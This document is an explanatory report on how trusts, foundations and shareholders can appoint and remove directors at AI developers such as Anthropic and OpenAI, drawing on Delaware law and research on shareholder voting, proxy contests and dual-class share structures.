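# Powers of trusts, foundations and outside directors to appoint and remove the boards of AI developers, and how well they work

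## How boards are chosen and what an outside overseer can control

A board of directors holds legal authority over a company, and in most companies the shareholders choose its members. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence have given much of that choice to someone else. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the operating company. Both are examples of overseer rights, which are powers over a company held by someone other than its ordinary shareholders, managers or regulators. Supporters expect these rights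 to restrain a company where shareholders would not.

### From shareholders to managers

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts the business and affairs of a company under the direction of its board. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires the people who do the work. Shareholders do not vote on products or research. Delaware's official guide to the statute lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions, although some major transactions also need shareholders' consent.

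By default, a board can hold a valid meeting when directors filling more than half of all its seats are present (the quorum), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a meeting and three of them can pass a motion. A company can change many of these defaults in its certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, or in its bylaws.

Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, so voting power need not match financial stake. A charter may create classes of shares with more votes, fewer votes or the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by business partners, has no votes except where the law requires them,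 and employees' Class E votes only on limited matters. A single Class F share gives the co-founders' company, the Founder LLC, 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Trust elects its directors through Class T. Neither Class F nor Class T has any claim on profits.

Unless a company has chosen another rule, directors are elected by plurality, which means the candidates with the most votes take the seats, however few votes they receive. In an uncontested election, where there are as many candidates as seats, shareholders can only support a candidate or withhold their votes, and a single vote in favour is enough to win. A company may instead adopt majority voting, which requires more votes for a candidate than against. Even then, a sitting director who loses stays in office until a successor qualifies or the director resigns or is removed. Companies can avoid this by having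 directors sign resignations in advance that take effect if they lose the vote.

Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director before the term ends, normally with or without cause. The statute doesn't define "cause", but lawyers generally take it to mean serious wrongdoing or incapacity, not a disagreement over policy. A staggered board has two or three groups of directors, with only one group up for election each year. Its shareholders can remove directors mid-term only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. With seven directors in three groups, replacing a majority takes two annual meetings. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards for annual elections, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, but Anthropic plans to adopt one once the Class F share is gone.

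When the holders of a special class of shares elect a director, only they can remove that director without cause. Public shareholders therefore cannot vote out a director the Trust chose just because they dislike how that director votes.

How quickly shareholders can act depends on who holds the votes. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, only the board or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting. If the board sets a date for determining who may vote, it must fall 10 to 60 days before the meeting. If a company fails to hold its annual meeting, a shareholder may have to wait until 13 months after the last one before asking the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order it. Unless the charter forbids it, holders with enough votes can avoid these delays by signing a written consent, which requires no meeting or advance notice. The owner of the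 only share in a class can do this with one signature, but at a company with thousands of shareholders, someone has to campaign for signatures and deliver enough of them to the company within 60 days of the first.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder elects most of the board. Stock exchanges excuse such companies from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power. According to The Standard's report, Anthropic has used the exemption to have its president, Daniela Amodei, sit on the committee that nominates directors, which would otherwise consist of independent directors.

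### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's operating company. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

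The duty is broad but narrowly enforced. Members of the public cannot sue directors to enforce it. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Most decisions that look reckless would meet this standard if the directors had read the papers and had no personal stake. A charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for bad faith or disloyalty, but without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither unless the charter provides otherwise. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders.

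Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Many investment funds easily meet the $2 million threshold. Suits still appear to be rare, and once a company has listed, the ownership requirement is probably not the main reason. A shareholder who sues to make directors give more weight to the public has to pay for the suit, directors seldom fail the legal test, and winning may lower the value of the shares.

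Anthropic similarly concluded in its account of the Trust that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone outside the company. It created the Trust to provide that accountability.

### Overseer rights from weakest to strongest

| Right | What its holder can stop | What its holder cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Information: notice of plans, or access to documents | Being taken by surprise | Any decision |
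| Advice: a hearing before the decision | A decision without prior discussion | A decision whose makers have listened and disagree |
| Consent: approval of a named decision | That decision, for as long as the holder refuses | Anything outside the list |
| Appointment: choice of a director | Someone else taking that seat | What the director does once in office |
| Removal: dismissal of a director mid-term | That director's further votes | A decision already taken, or the chief executive's employment |
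| Direct command: power to decide in the board's place | Any decision within the scope of the power | Decisions outside that scope |

These rights are ranked by how much of the company's business each can affect, so the ranking does not apply to individual decisions. A consent right over model releases, for example, would stop a release more surely than the power to dismiss the entire board. The powers to appoint and remove directors also depend on each other. Without the power to remove, an overseer must wait for a director's term to end before appointing a replacement. An overseer who can only remove directors may see others fill the seat with someone who thinks like the director who was dismissed.

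Several of these rights exist at Anthropic. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees receive advance notice of certain important board actions and may request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse a request for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding plainly unreasonable expense. Before choosing new trustees, the existing ones must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but need not follow them. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the charter before the listing, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent.

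Delaware law allows a company's charter to give some or all of the board's powers to another person, which can include direct command over the company. The Trust has no such command over Anthropic's chief executive. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the powers in Anthropic's prospectus operate through the choice of board members.

### An objection to a model release

Suppose a company has seven directors, including the chief executive. Five outside trustees hold the single share that lets them elect and remove four of the seven. Management plans to release a new model in three weeks, but the trustees think the safety testing is inadequate.

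1. The trustees find out. This takes no vote, but it may take time. Unless releases are among the actions that require notice, the trustees may first hear of this one from the press. A request for the test results adds days, or longer if the company has grounds to refuse.
2. They object to the chief executive and the board. Nobody votes and nobody has to change anything.
3. They decide whether to use their share. Under Delaware's default rule for joint holders a majority of those voting binds the rest, so three of five suffice. With one trustee absent and the others split two against two, any of them may ask the Court of Chancery to appoint an extra person, which could use up the three weeks.
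4. The sitting board votes on a delay. Directors can act without a meeting only if every one of them consents, so a chief executive who opposes the delay can insist on a meeting. That costs days. If the four directors whom the trustees elected agree with the objection, they can outvote the other three and the matter is over.
5. If those directors side with management, the trustees remove one or more of them by written consent. This can happen in a day.
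6. The trustees elect replacements. The same document will do if they have candidates ready; otherwise the search may last months. Anthropic spent a year choosing its first trustees, and loops counted one of the Trust's four board seats as vacant on 7 October 2026.
7. The new directors study the evidence, meet and vote. The lenient PBC test protects only informed decisions, so they have a legal reason not to hurry.
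8. The chief executive carries out the decision, or the board votes to dismiss the chief executive and finds a successor. Meanwhile any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to rule on whether the removals were valid.

Signing is the trustees' fastest step in this sequence, but it is of little use without replacement candidates. If they remove all four directors they chose and replace none, the remaining three are too few for the default quorum. The board then cannot order a delay, while managers continue with the release under their existing authority. If the trustees remove just one, the board could tie, with three of their choices on one side and the three other directors on the other. Under Anthropic's charter before the listing, as loops describes it, the chief executive broke ties.

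A consent right over even one seat would weaken the trustees further. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says that the board's nominating committee must agree before one of the Trust's four directors takes or leaves the seat. This is weak evidence, because it is an aggregator's version of a news report. If it is right, the Trust acting alone can replace three of the seven directors, which is not a majority.

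The trustees never vote on the release itself. They can change who decides, but the new directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the trustees, and may read the same test results and approve the release. A removal right can also work without being used, if directors give way at the fourth step because they know the trustees can replace them. Anthropic's account relies largely on this kind of influence. The company expects accountability to the Trust to shape directors' incentives, and does not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Such influence leaves little public record, so claims about it are hard to check.

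### Two claims, and a definition of flagrant misconduct

The first claim to test is that shareholder votes check only flagrant misconduct. The second is that the right to appoint and remove directors is a stronger check when held by people who are not ordinary shareholders.

The meaning of "flagrant" must not depend on how anyone voted, or the first claim becomes true by definition. Here misconduct is flagrant if, at the time of the vote, the main facts are public and hardly in dispute, and the misconduct has cost shareholders money. The facts are hardly in dispute if the company has admitted them or if a court, a regulator or an independent investigation has established them. The cost can be a fine, a settlement, lost business or a fall in the share price. Anything else is a contestable judgement, including most decisions to release an AI model whose dangers experts assess differently. Harm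 that emerges later does not make the earlier decision flagrant.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows why the date matters. For years, it resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders who voted in the earlier years had to judge the risk before anyone knew what it would cost.

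Delaware law sometimes allows directors to be removed only for something close to flagrant misconduct. Shareholders of a company with a staggered board generally need cause to remove a director mid-term. The Court of Chancery can also remove a director, but only after a felony conviction or a judgment of disloyalty connected with the director's duties to the company. It must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

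Evidence that shareholders regularly unseat directors over strategy or disputed risks would count against the first claim, because it would show that their votes check more than flagrant misconduct. The claim would also be weaker if directors usually keep their seats after open scandals, since votes would then check less than it allows. Testing the second claim requires comparing cases in which an outside overseer changed a contestable decision that shareholders would probably have let stand with cases in which an overseer with the same powers did nothing or tried and failed.

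## Do shareholder votes stop only flagrant misconduct?

The argument that shareholder votes stop only flagrant misconduct rests on how little a small shareholder gains from voting well. Someone who owns a millionth of a company must spend all the time and money needed to study its board, but receives only a millionth of any gain. Most small shareholders therefore have good reason to ignore the vote or support the board's nominees. They hear about flagrant misconduct in the news, without having to study the board. On this view, nothing less obvious will get thousands of scattered shareholders to vote the same way.

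### Why directors rarely lose

Delaware's courts often defer to directors on the ground that unhappy shareholders can vote them out. Bebchuk (2007), in *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise*, counted how often shareholders get that chance. Between 1996 and 2005, challengers filed papers to seek other shareholders' votes in 303 cases. Of these, 74 involved no board seats, 88 were mainly about selling the company, and 23 concerned the structure of investment funds. In the other 118, or about 12 a year among all US public companies, a rival team wanted to run the company differently. Only 24 of these contests were at companies worth more than $200 million, and the challengers won eight of those.

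Bebchuk left out fights over the sale of a company because he wanted to know whether shareholders could replace the board of a company that would stay independent. Directors can also lose their seats in fights over a sale, but including all 88 of these fights brings the total to only about 21 a year.

Bebchuk mainly blames the rarity of contests on their cost. He thinks it unlikely that shareholders were simply content, since hundreds of companies had recently restated their earnings and many boards had ignored proposals that most shareholders supported. To illustrate the cost problem, he describes an investor who owns 3% of a $200 million company and could mount a contest for $500,000, with an even chance of winning and recovering the money only if it wins. On average the contest would make the company $5 million more valuable, even after the board had spent company money defending itself.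 The investor's share of that gain is $150,000, but its expected cost is $250,000, so it doesn't mount the contest, even though shareholders as a whole would gain ten times the $500,000 it would take.

Challengers also have to persuade shareholders that they would do better than the current directors, and they often can't name their choice of chief executive in advance. Investment managers who want a company's business, such as running its pension plan, may hesitate to vote against its board.

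Replacing a single director has become easier since September 2022, when federal rules began requiring both sides in a contest to list every candidate on the same voting card. Shareholders no longer have to accept a challenger's whole team. Even so, contests have not surged. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) reports that activist campaigns at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large US companies, fell by nearly 75% between 2024 and 2026, while the share heading for a contested vote rose from 7% to 38%. Together, these figures imply slightly more contests than before, but from a low base.

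In an ordinary year, almost every director runs unopposed. *Electing Directors* (Cai, Garner and Walkling, 2009) examined 13,384 director elections at 2,488 shareholder meetings from 2003 to 2005. Even poorly performing directors and directors of poorly performing companies normally received more than 90% of the vote. Support was much lower only for directors who attended less than 75% of board meetings, who received 14% fewer votes, and for those opposed by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), who received 19% fewer. ISS is the leading proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how investment funds should vote. Even these directors usually won, because they had so many votes to spare.

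Support is just as high today, averaging 95% in the first half of 2026, according to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore. By 21 May, Boardroom Alpha (2026) had counted 18 directors, at 14 companies, who received less than half the vote. Shareholders also hold an advisory vote on executives' pay (say on pay). Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that boards lost 19 of 2,179 such votes, or 0.9%. Five of the losing boards were at companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest companies. All five companies had made an unusually large grant of shares, according to *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* (Maister and Sparling, 2026).

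Directors who lose an uncontested election often stay on the board. Three directors of Cablevision, a cable company that the Dolan family controlled, lost in both 2010 and 2012 and were still on the board in 2013. *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala, 2016) cites them as an example of what critics call "zombie directors". Most shareholders appear to accept the practice. In 2026 John Chevedden, an individual investor who files hundreds of proposals a year, asked several companies to make losing directors leave within nine months. His proposals won 14.8% of the vote on average, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026).

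Directors can keep their seats even after flagrant misconduct. In September 2016, US authorities fined the bank Wells Fargo $185 million because its employees had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. ISS recommended votes against 12 of the bank's 15 directors at the next annual meeting, in April 2017, but all 15 won. The chairman, Stephen Sanger, received only 56% of the vote and left at the end of the year.

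### How a vote can work without defeating anyone

Sanger's departure suggests a reply to Bebchuk. Directors may leave, or change what they are doing, because a bad result embarrasses them or because they fear a worse one next year. If so, counting only defeats leaves out most of the effect of voting.

Aggarwal and colleagues studied 59,568 elections of outside directors between 2003 and 2010. Shareholders withheld 5.87% of votes on average, and at least 30% in 2,041 elections. Of the directors who had at least 30% of votes withheld, 3.11% left the board by the end of the company's financial year, compared with 1.93% of other directors. The figure rose to 5.79% for those unpopular directors who did not sit on the audit, pay or nominating committee. Unpopular directors who stayed were more likely to lose a place on one of those committees, and they tended to hold fewer seats on other boards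 afterwards. *The power of shareholder votes* (2019), the article that followed, reaches the same conclusions.

When a company is in trouble, its directors may lose votes and also leave, without the lost votes causing the departures. The researchers therefore compared directors on the same board in the same year, and found that those with more votes withheld than their colleagues were still more likely to leave. This rules out causes that affect the whole board equally, but not causes particular to one director. For example, a director who has lost interest and misses meetings may have been planning to resign anyway.

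Even if the votes caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 24 departures among the 2,041 unpopular directors. The true number may be higher, because the count excludes directors who left after the financial year ended. But about 97% of directors who lost the support of at least 30% of voters were still on the board at the end of that year.

Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2017), in *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections*, found no link between low support and departures, even among directors who lost. Their 23,844 observations from S&P 500 companies over the same years included only 18 majority defeats, so they could easily have missed an effect this small. More usefully, they asked why shareholders withheld votes and whether companies then fixed the problem.

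Funds seldom explained their votes, so the researchers used ISS's published reasons as a substitute. This is reasonable, since shareholders withheld 24.7% of votes on average when ISS opposed a director and 3.6% when it did not. No director lost a majority without ISS's opposition. ISS objected to an individual in 38.1% of cases, usually over independence; to a committee in 28.6%, almost always over executives' pay; and to the whole board in 33.3%, mostly for ignoring a proposal that a majority of shareholders had backed. It rarely objected that directors lacked the right expertise for the company. More recently, Aggarwal, Dahiya and Yilmaz examined investors' own explanations in *Why Do Investors Vote Against Corporate Directors* and found similar concerns about independence, length of service, too many other commitments and board diversity.

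Companies fixed the problem that had led shareholders to withhold votes in 39.0% to 47.7% of cases, depending on how partial fixes are counted. Ertimur and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the votes helped cause this. Some boards had refused to replace staggered terms with annual elections after a majority of shareholders asked them to. When shareholders withheld many votes for that reason, the chance that the company switched to annual elections rose from 4.9% to 36.9%, but it did not change when they withheld votes for other reasons. A general trend toward annual elections would have affected both groups. Private pressure from large investors may still have contributed. Companies that fixed the problem performed no better afterwards than those that did not.

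Other links between votes and later events are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues found that chief executives were paid less and dismissed more often after low votes. Ertimur and colleagues suspect that private pressure from big investors explains much of this, because most of these changes were not among investors' reasons for withholding votes. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben followed 620 advisory proposals that won a majority between 1997 and 2004, and found that outside directors who carried them out were one-fifth less likely to lose their seats. This too is only a correlation, since boards that listen to shareholders may also be better run in other ways.

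The evidence of causation is stronger for contested elections. Companies that attract a challenger are usually in worse shape, so their directors' careers might suffer anyway. Fos (2013), in *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests*, describes how he and Margarita Tsoutsoura addressed this by comparing directors on the same staggered board, using contests from 1996 to 2010. On such boards, a schedule set years earlier determines which directors must stand when a challenger appears. Those who had to stand went on to lose an average of 0.65 seats on other boards, compared with 0.44 for colleagues who did not. *Shareholder democracy in play* (2014), their published article, puts the difference at 58%. The comparison isn't perfect, because a challenger can wait for a year in which the weakest directors are up for election. But it is good evidence that facing a contest damages a director's career,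 which gives directors a reason to settle with critics early.

Many of the challengers are hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. Their managers typically keep 20% of the profits, so they have a much stronger reason than most shareholders to study a company. *The Returns to Hedge Fund Activism* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) covers 1,059 campaigns by 236 funds between 2001 and 2006. The funds achieved their main aim in 40.6% of campaigns and part of it in another 25.8%. They usually owned only 5% to 10% of the company, and most campaigns were not confrontational, as Brav and colleagues note in a companion article. Share prices rose 7% to 8% more than expected around the time the funds announced their stakes.

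Few of these campaigns were about misconduct. The funds wanted more independent directors or seats for investors in 15.0% of cases, a sale to another company in 14.0%, and greater efficiency in 12.4%. They tried to remove the chief executive or chairman in 5.6%. Most targets were profitable companies that paid out less to shareholders than similar firms did.

Brav, Jiang and Li (2022), in *Governance by Persuasion*, assembled data on 4,657 hedge fund campaigns from 1994 to 2018 and reviewed other research on them. After a campaign, senior managers and directors left at nearly twice the normal rate. But funds choose companies where they expect change, and some of it would have happened without them. Brav, Jiang and Li acknowledge that comparing targets with similar companies does not separate the effect of the funds' pressure from their skill at picking companies. Critics say the funds raise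 share prices by harming companies' long-term prospects, but Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, followed companies for five years and found no support for that claim.

Hedge funds are still not a check on harm to outsiders, because they intervene where they expect to make money. In the 2001–2006 campaigns, they also mostly avoided very large companies and those with heavy research spending, whose value is hard to judge from outside the company. Leading AI developers are very large and spend heavily on research.

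### ExxonMobil in 2021

The best-known contest over a disputed long-run risk took place at the oil company ExxonMobil. Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the shares, nominated four candidates for the board. It argued that Exxon had spent too much on projects with poor returns and had no credible plan for a world that uses less oil. The board answered that demand for oil would remain strong and its strategy was sound. Experts disagreed about how quickly demand would fall, and the challenge did not depend on proof of wrongdoing. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of the four candidates to the 12-member board. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, voted for three of the four, and its rival Vanguard voted for two.

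By Bebchuk's arithmetic, this contest was not worth running. If new directors had added $10 billion to Exxon's value, Engine No. 1's share of the gain would have been $2 million, and the campaign cost several times that. But the firm was also building a business, and the victory made it famous. The following month it launched a fund for small investors with the ticker symbol VOTE. Few challengers can expect a win to help their business this much.

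Exxon had also lost $22 billion in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for oil, and its shares had lagged behind those of rivals for years. A fund manager with no view on climate change could vote for the challengers on financial grounds. In 2024, after Exxon had made very large profits for two years, the California pension fund CalPERS voted against all of the company's directors because Exxon had sued shareholders who wanted faster cuts in emissions. Every director won easily. The two votes differed in other ways, including that no rival candidates stood in 2024, but they suggest that the poor returns mattered a great deal in 2021.

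The new directors did not turn Exxon away from oil. They held three of the 12 board seats, so they could not impose a different strategy on their own. Darren Woods remained chief executive, and in 2023 the company agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large US oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon did raise its planned spending on lower-emission businesses and set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, though other oil companies were making similar promises.

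### Suing directors for failed oversight

Shareholders who can't outvote a board may be able to sue it. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. A claim that directors failed to oversee the company is called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. Chancellor William Allen, who decided that case, called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

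The board normally decides whether the company sues. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must first show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, usually because they face a substantial risk of being held personally liable. The shareholder must then meet the test that Delaware's Supreme Court set out in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had a system and consciously ignored the problems reported through it. In both cases they must have acted in bad faith, and even gross carelessness does not meet that standard.

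A few suits have gotten past the early stages. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Two years later the Delaware Court of Chancery let a similar suit proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The parties in the Boeing suit settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

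A Caremark suit is of little use when directors knew about a risk and chose to take it. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most claims against Citigroup's directors over the bank's huge mortgage losses, including the claim that they had ignored warning signs. The court would not treat a bad business bet as a failure of oversight. A board that reads a worrying safety report and releases a product anyway is therefore better protected than a board that never asks for a report, as long as the release is legal. Caremark suits give directors a reason to monitor dangers, but not to be cautious about them. The suits also don't cover all flagrant misconduct, since wrongdoing can be public, undisputed and costly without any director having acted in bad faith.

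### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Several changes in US rules have weakened these tools. Funds that don't seek to influence control of a company can report their holdings on a short form. Under guidance that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued to large investors in February 2025, a fund may now lose that right if it tells a company that it will vote against directors unless the company makes a particular change. Such threats are one of the main ways a vote can influence a company without defeating any directors.

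In November 2025, SEC staff also stopped judging most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals from the ballot. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder with a fairly small stake put a proposal on the company's ballot. Most proposals are advisory, and companies can leave out some kinds, such as those about ordinary business. A shareholder who thinks a company has wrongly excluded a proposal now generally has to sue.

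Companies have not used this freedom as widely as many people expected. Westcott, whose firm advises companies on shareholder votes, found that companies excluded 22% of proposals in the 2026 season, compared with 24% in 2025. Six shareholders or groups of shareholders sued. Three companies settled, and a judge in Massachusetts ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal on deforestation. A court in Washington, D.C. declined to make two other companies include proposals. Campaigns to punish directors for excluding proposals failed. Chevedden targeted 20 directors, but six were not up for election because their boards were staggered. The number of proposals changed more, falling by about 20%, according to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore. Political pressure and falling support from investors probably explain part of that drop.

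Proxy advisers are under pressure too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on them, and Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, plans to stop offering standard voting recommendations in 2027. Westcott reports that ISS has less influence over pay votes than it once had, but Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) still describes sharp differences in 2026 between votes that ISS supported and those it opposed. If advisers lose their influence, funds may study more votes themselves, or they may support the board by default. Large revolts were almost unknown without ISS's backing in the years that Ertimur and colleagues studied, so there will probably be fewer of them if ISS becomes weaker.

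In March 2025 Delaware limited the documents that shareholders can inspect before they sue. Shareholders can now usually see formal records, such as minutes and board papers, but not emails. This makes Caremark claims harder to bring, because a case can't get past its first stage without evidence of what the directors knew. The same law made it easier for companies to defend deals with their directors or controlling shareholders.

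Companies can restrict shareholders further by moving to Texas. Under laws that Texas passed in 2025, a listed company can accept proposals only from holders of at least $1 million or 3% of its voting shares, and it can bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set amount, up to 3%. At a company of Exxon's size, a 3% stake costs more than $10 billion. Westcott reports that shareholders approved nearly all the moves to Texas that companies put to a vote in 2026, including Exxon's.

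### What provokes a revolt

| Cause | Usual response from shareholders | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagrant misconduct | More votes withheld, lawsuits | Directors win the vote, though some leave later |
| Poor returns | Hedge-fund campaigns, occasional contests | The company often changes course, and executives and directors leave more often |
| Governance breaches, such as excessive pay or an ignored proposal | Votes withheld on ISS's advice, failed pay votes | The company often fixes the problem, and directors stay |
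| Disputed risks | Advisory proposals | The proposal fails |

Flagrant misconduct turns shareholders against directors. Aggarwal and colleagues cite research showing that shareholders withhold more votes after accounting fraud, and after companies secretly backdate executives' stock options to make them more valuable. But every director can still keep their seat after a scandal, as happened at Wells Fargo.

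Poor returns often provoke more shareholder opposition than misconduct does. Shareholders withheld 4.78% of votes on average in 2006 and 7.89% in 2009, just after the financial crisis. A fall in the share price also gives a hedge fund a chance to profit by forcing a change, while a scandal does so only if it lowers the share price.

Shareholders regularly oppose governance breaches when they have a clear rule to apply. All eight proposals for annual director elections that reached a vote at Russell 3000 companies in the first half of 2026 passed, with average support of 82%. In the same year, shareholders rejected a record ten of 38 special payouts to executives after a takeover, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). An investor can tell whether a payout is too large without knowing much about the business.

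Shareholder proposals about disputed risks do worst. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted 41 votes on environmental proposals and 15 on artificial intelligence in the first half of 2026, and none won a majority. AI proposals about practical matters such as energy, water and data averaged between 10% and 22% support, but those that asked for new oversight or responsible AI governance generally received 4% or less. But five proposals on political spending won majorities in 2025. Companies also sometimes reach a private agreement with a shareholder before a vote, so the results understate shareholders' influence by an unknown amount.

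Shareholders act against poor returns and breaches of governance rules, often successfully, and directors may keep their seats despite flagrant misconduct. The claim that votes stop only flagrant misconduct is therefore wrong. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that shareholders seldom stop a company from taking a disputed risk with other people's safety while the business is doing well. ExxonMobil is not a clear exception, because its business was doing badly. The hardest case for shareholder votes is an AI developer whose new model raises its share price while experts disagree about how dangerous the model is.

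## What shareholders can do at AI developers

At several leading AI developers, outside shareholders would lose a vote even if they all agreed. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, and Elon Musk has high-vote shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. At Microsoft, which builds AI models and has a large stake in OpenAI, shareholders face only the usual obstacles at a big company.

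### Who holds the votes

Microsoft has a single class of shares with one vote each. Its largest shareholders are index fund managers, each with less than a tenth of the votes. A majority of shareholders could replace the board, but scattered investors rarely organise to do so.

Alphabet, which owns Google, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, so together they have a majority. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet discloses, has 2.5%. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, which reduces the founders' share of the company without reducing their share of the votes.

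Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, also holds shares with ten votes each. He has about 3.42 billion votes, according to the newsletter *Meta AGM Results*, which cites Meta's proxy statement. The attendance figures in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) imply a total of about 5.62 billion votes, so he holds 60.8% of them.

SpaceX listed in June 2026 with a share structure that concentrated power with Musk, as The Straits Times notes. Because SpaceX is a Texas corporation, it can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at the offer price, so a 3% stake would have cost about $53 billion.

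At Anthropic, the Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". Those holders' votes would decide a matter only if the founders deadlocked. Even without the founders' share, public shareholders could elect only three of the seven directors.

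Some of Anthropic's biggest investors have even less say than public shareholders. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Stakes that large give them a strong reason to study the company closely, but Lichtenberg lists both among the holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares.

### How a majority can disappear

Suppose a controller holds a share *f* of the votes and opposes a proposal, and a fraction *u* of the other votes supports it. If everyone votes, the recorded support is:

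(1 − *f*) × *u*

At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1% of the votes, so they can defeat a proposal even if every other vote supports it. If 80% of the other votes support a proposal that the founders oppose, recorded support is 39.9% (0.499 × 0.80), which looks like an ordinary defeat. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, counting some options and unvested shares, according to figures in Financial Express. The other 49.9% of votes includes these shares, so if the founders voted them against the proposal too, support among outside shareholders would be higher than 80%.

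The same formula also gives an estimate of support among the other shareholders, if recorded support is divided by (1 − *f*). At Anthropic, recorded support above about 25% would mean that most of them were in favour.

In practice the threshold is lower, because founders vote all their shares while many other holders don't vote, and brokers cannot vote their customers' shares on most matters without instructions. Zuckerberg has 60.8% of Meta's votes, but he cast 68.8% of the votes in the May 2026 director elections. Recorded support of 15.6% was therefore enough to show a majority of the other votes cast.

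| Company | Votes in founders' or insiders' class | Recorded support if 80% of other votes are in favour and everyone votes | The same at 2026 turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None | 80% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 50.1% | 40% | No annual meeting since listing |
| Alphabet | 58.9% | 33% | 26% |
| Meta | 60.8% (Zuckerberg alone) | 31% | 25% |

In June 2026 a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote received only 31.1% of the vote, although most outside votes appear to have supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates outside support at 95.9%, assuming that all Class B votes were cast against the proposal. Some Class B holders are not insiders, however, and may have voted differently. Excluding only Page's and Brin's votes lowers the estimate to about 79%.

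The choice of method matters more when the result is close. According to the same analysis, only 40.7% of outside votes favoured Alphabet's executive pay. If only Page's and Brin's votes are removed, the figure is about 51%. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so nobody outside the company can tell which figure is right.

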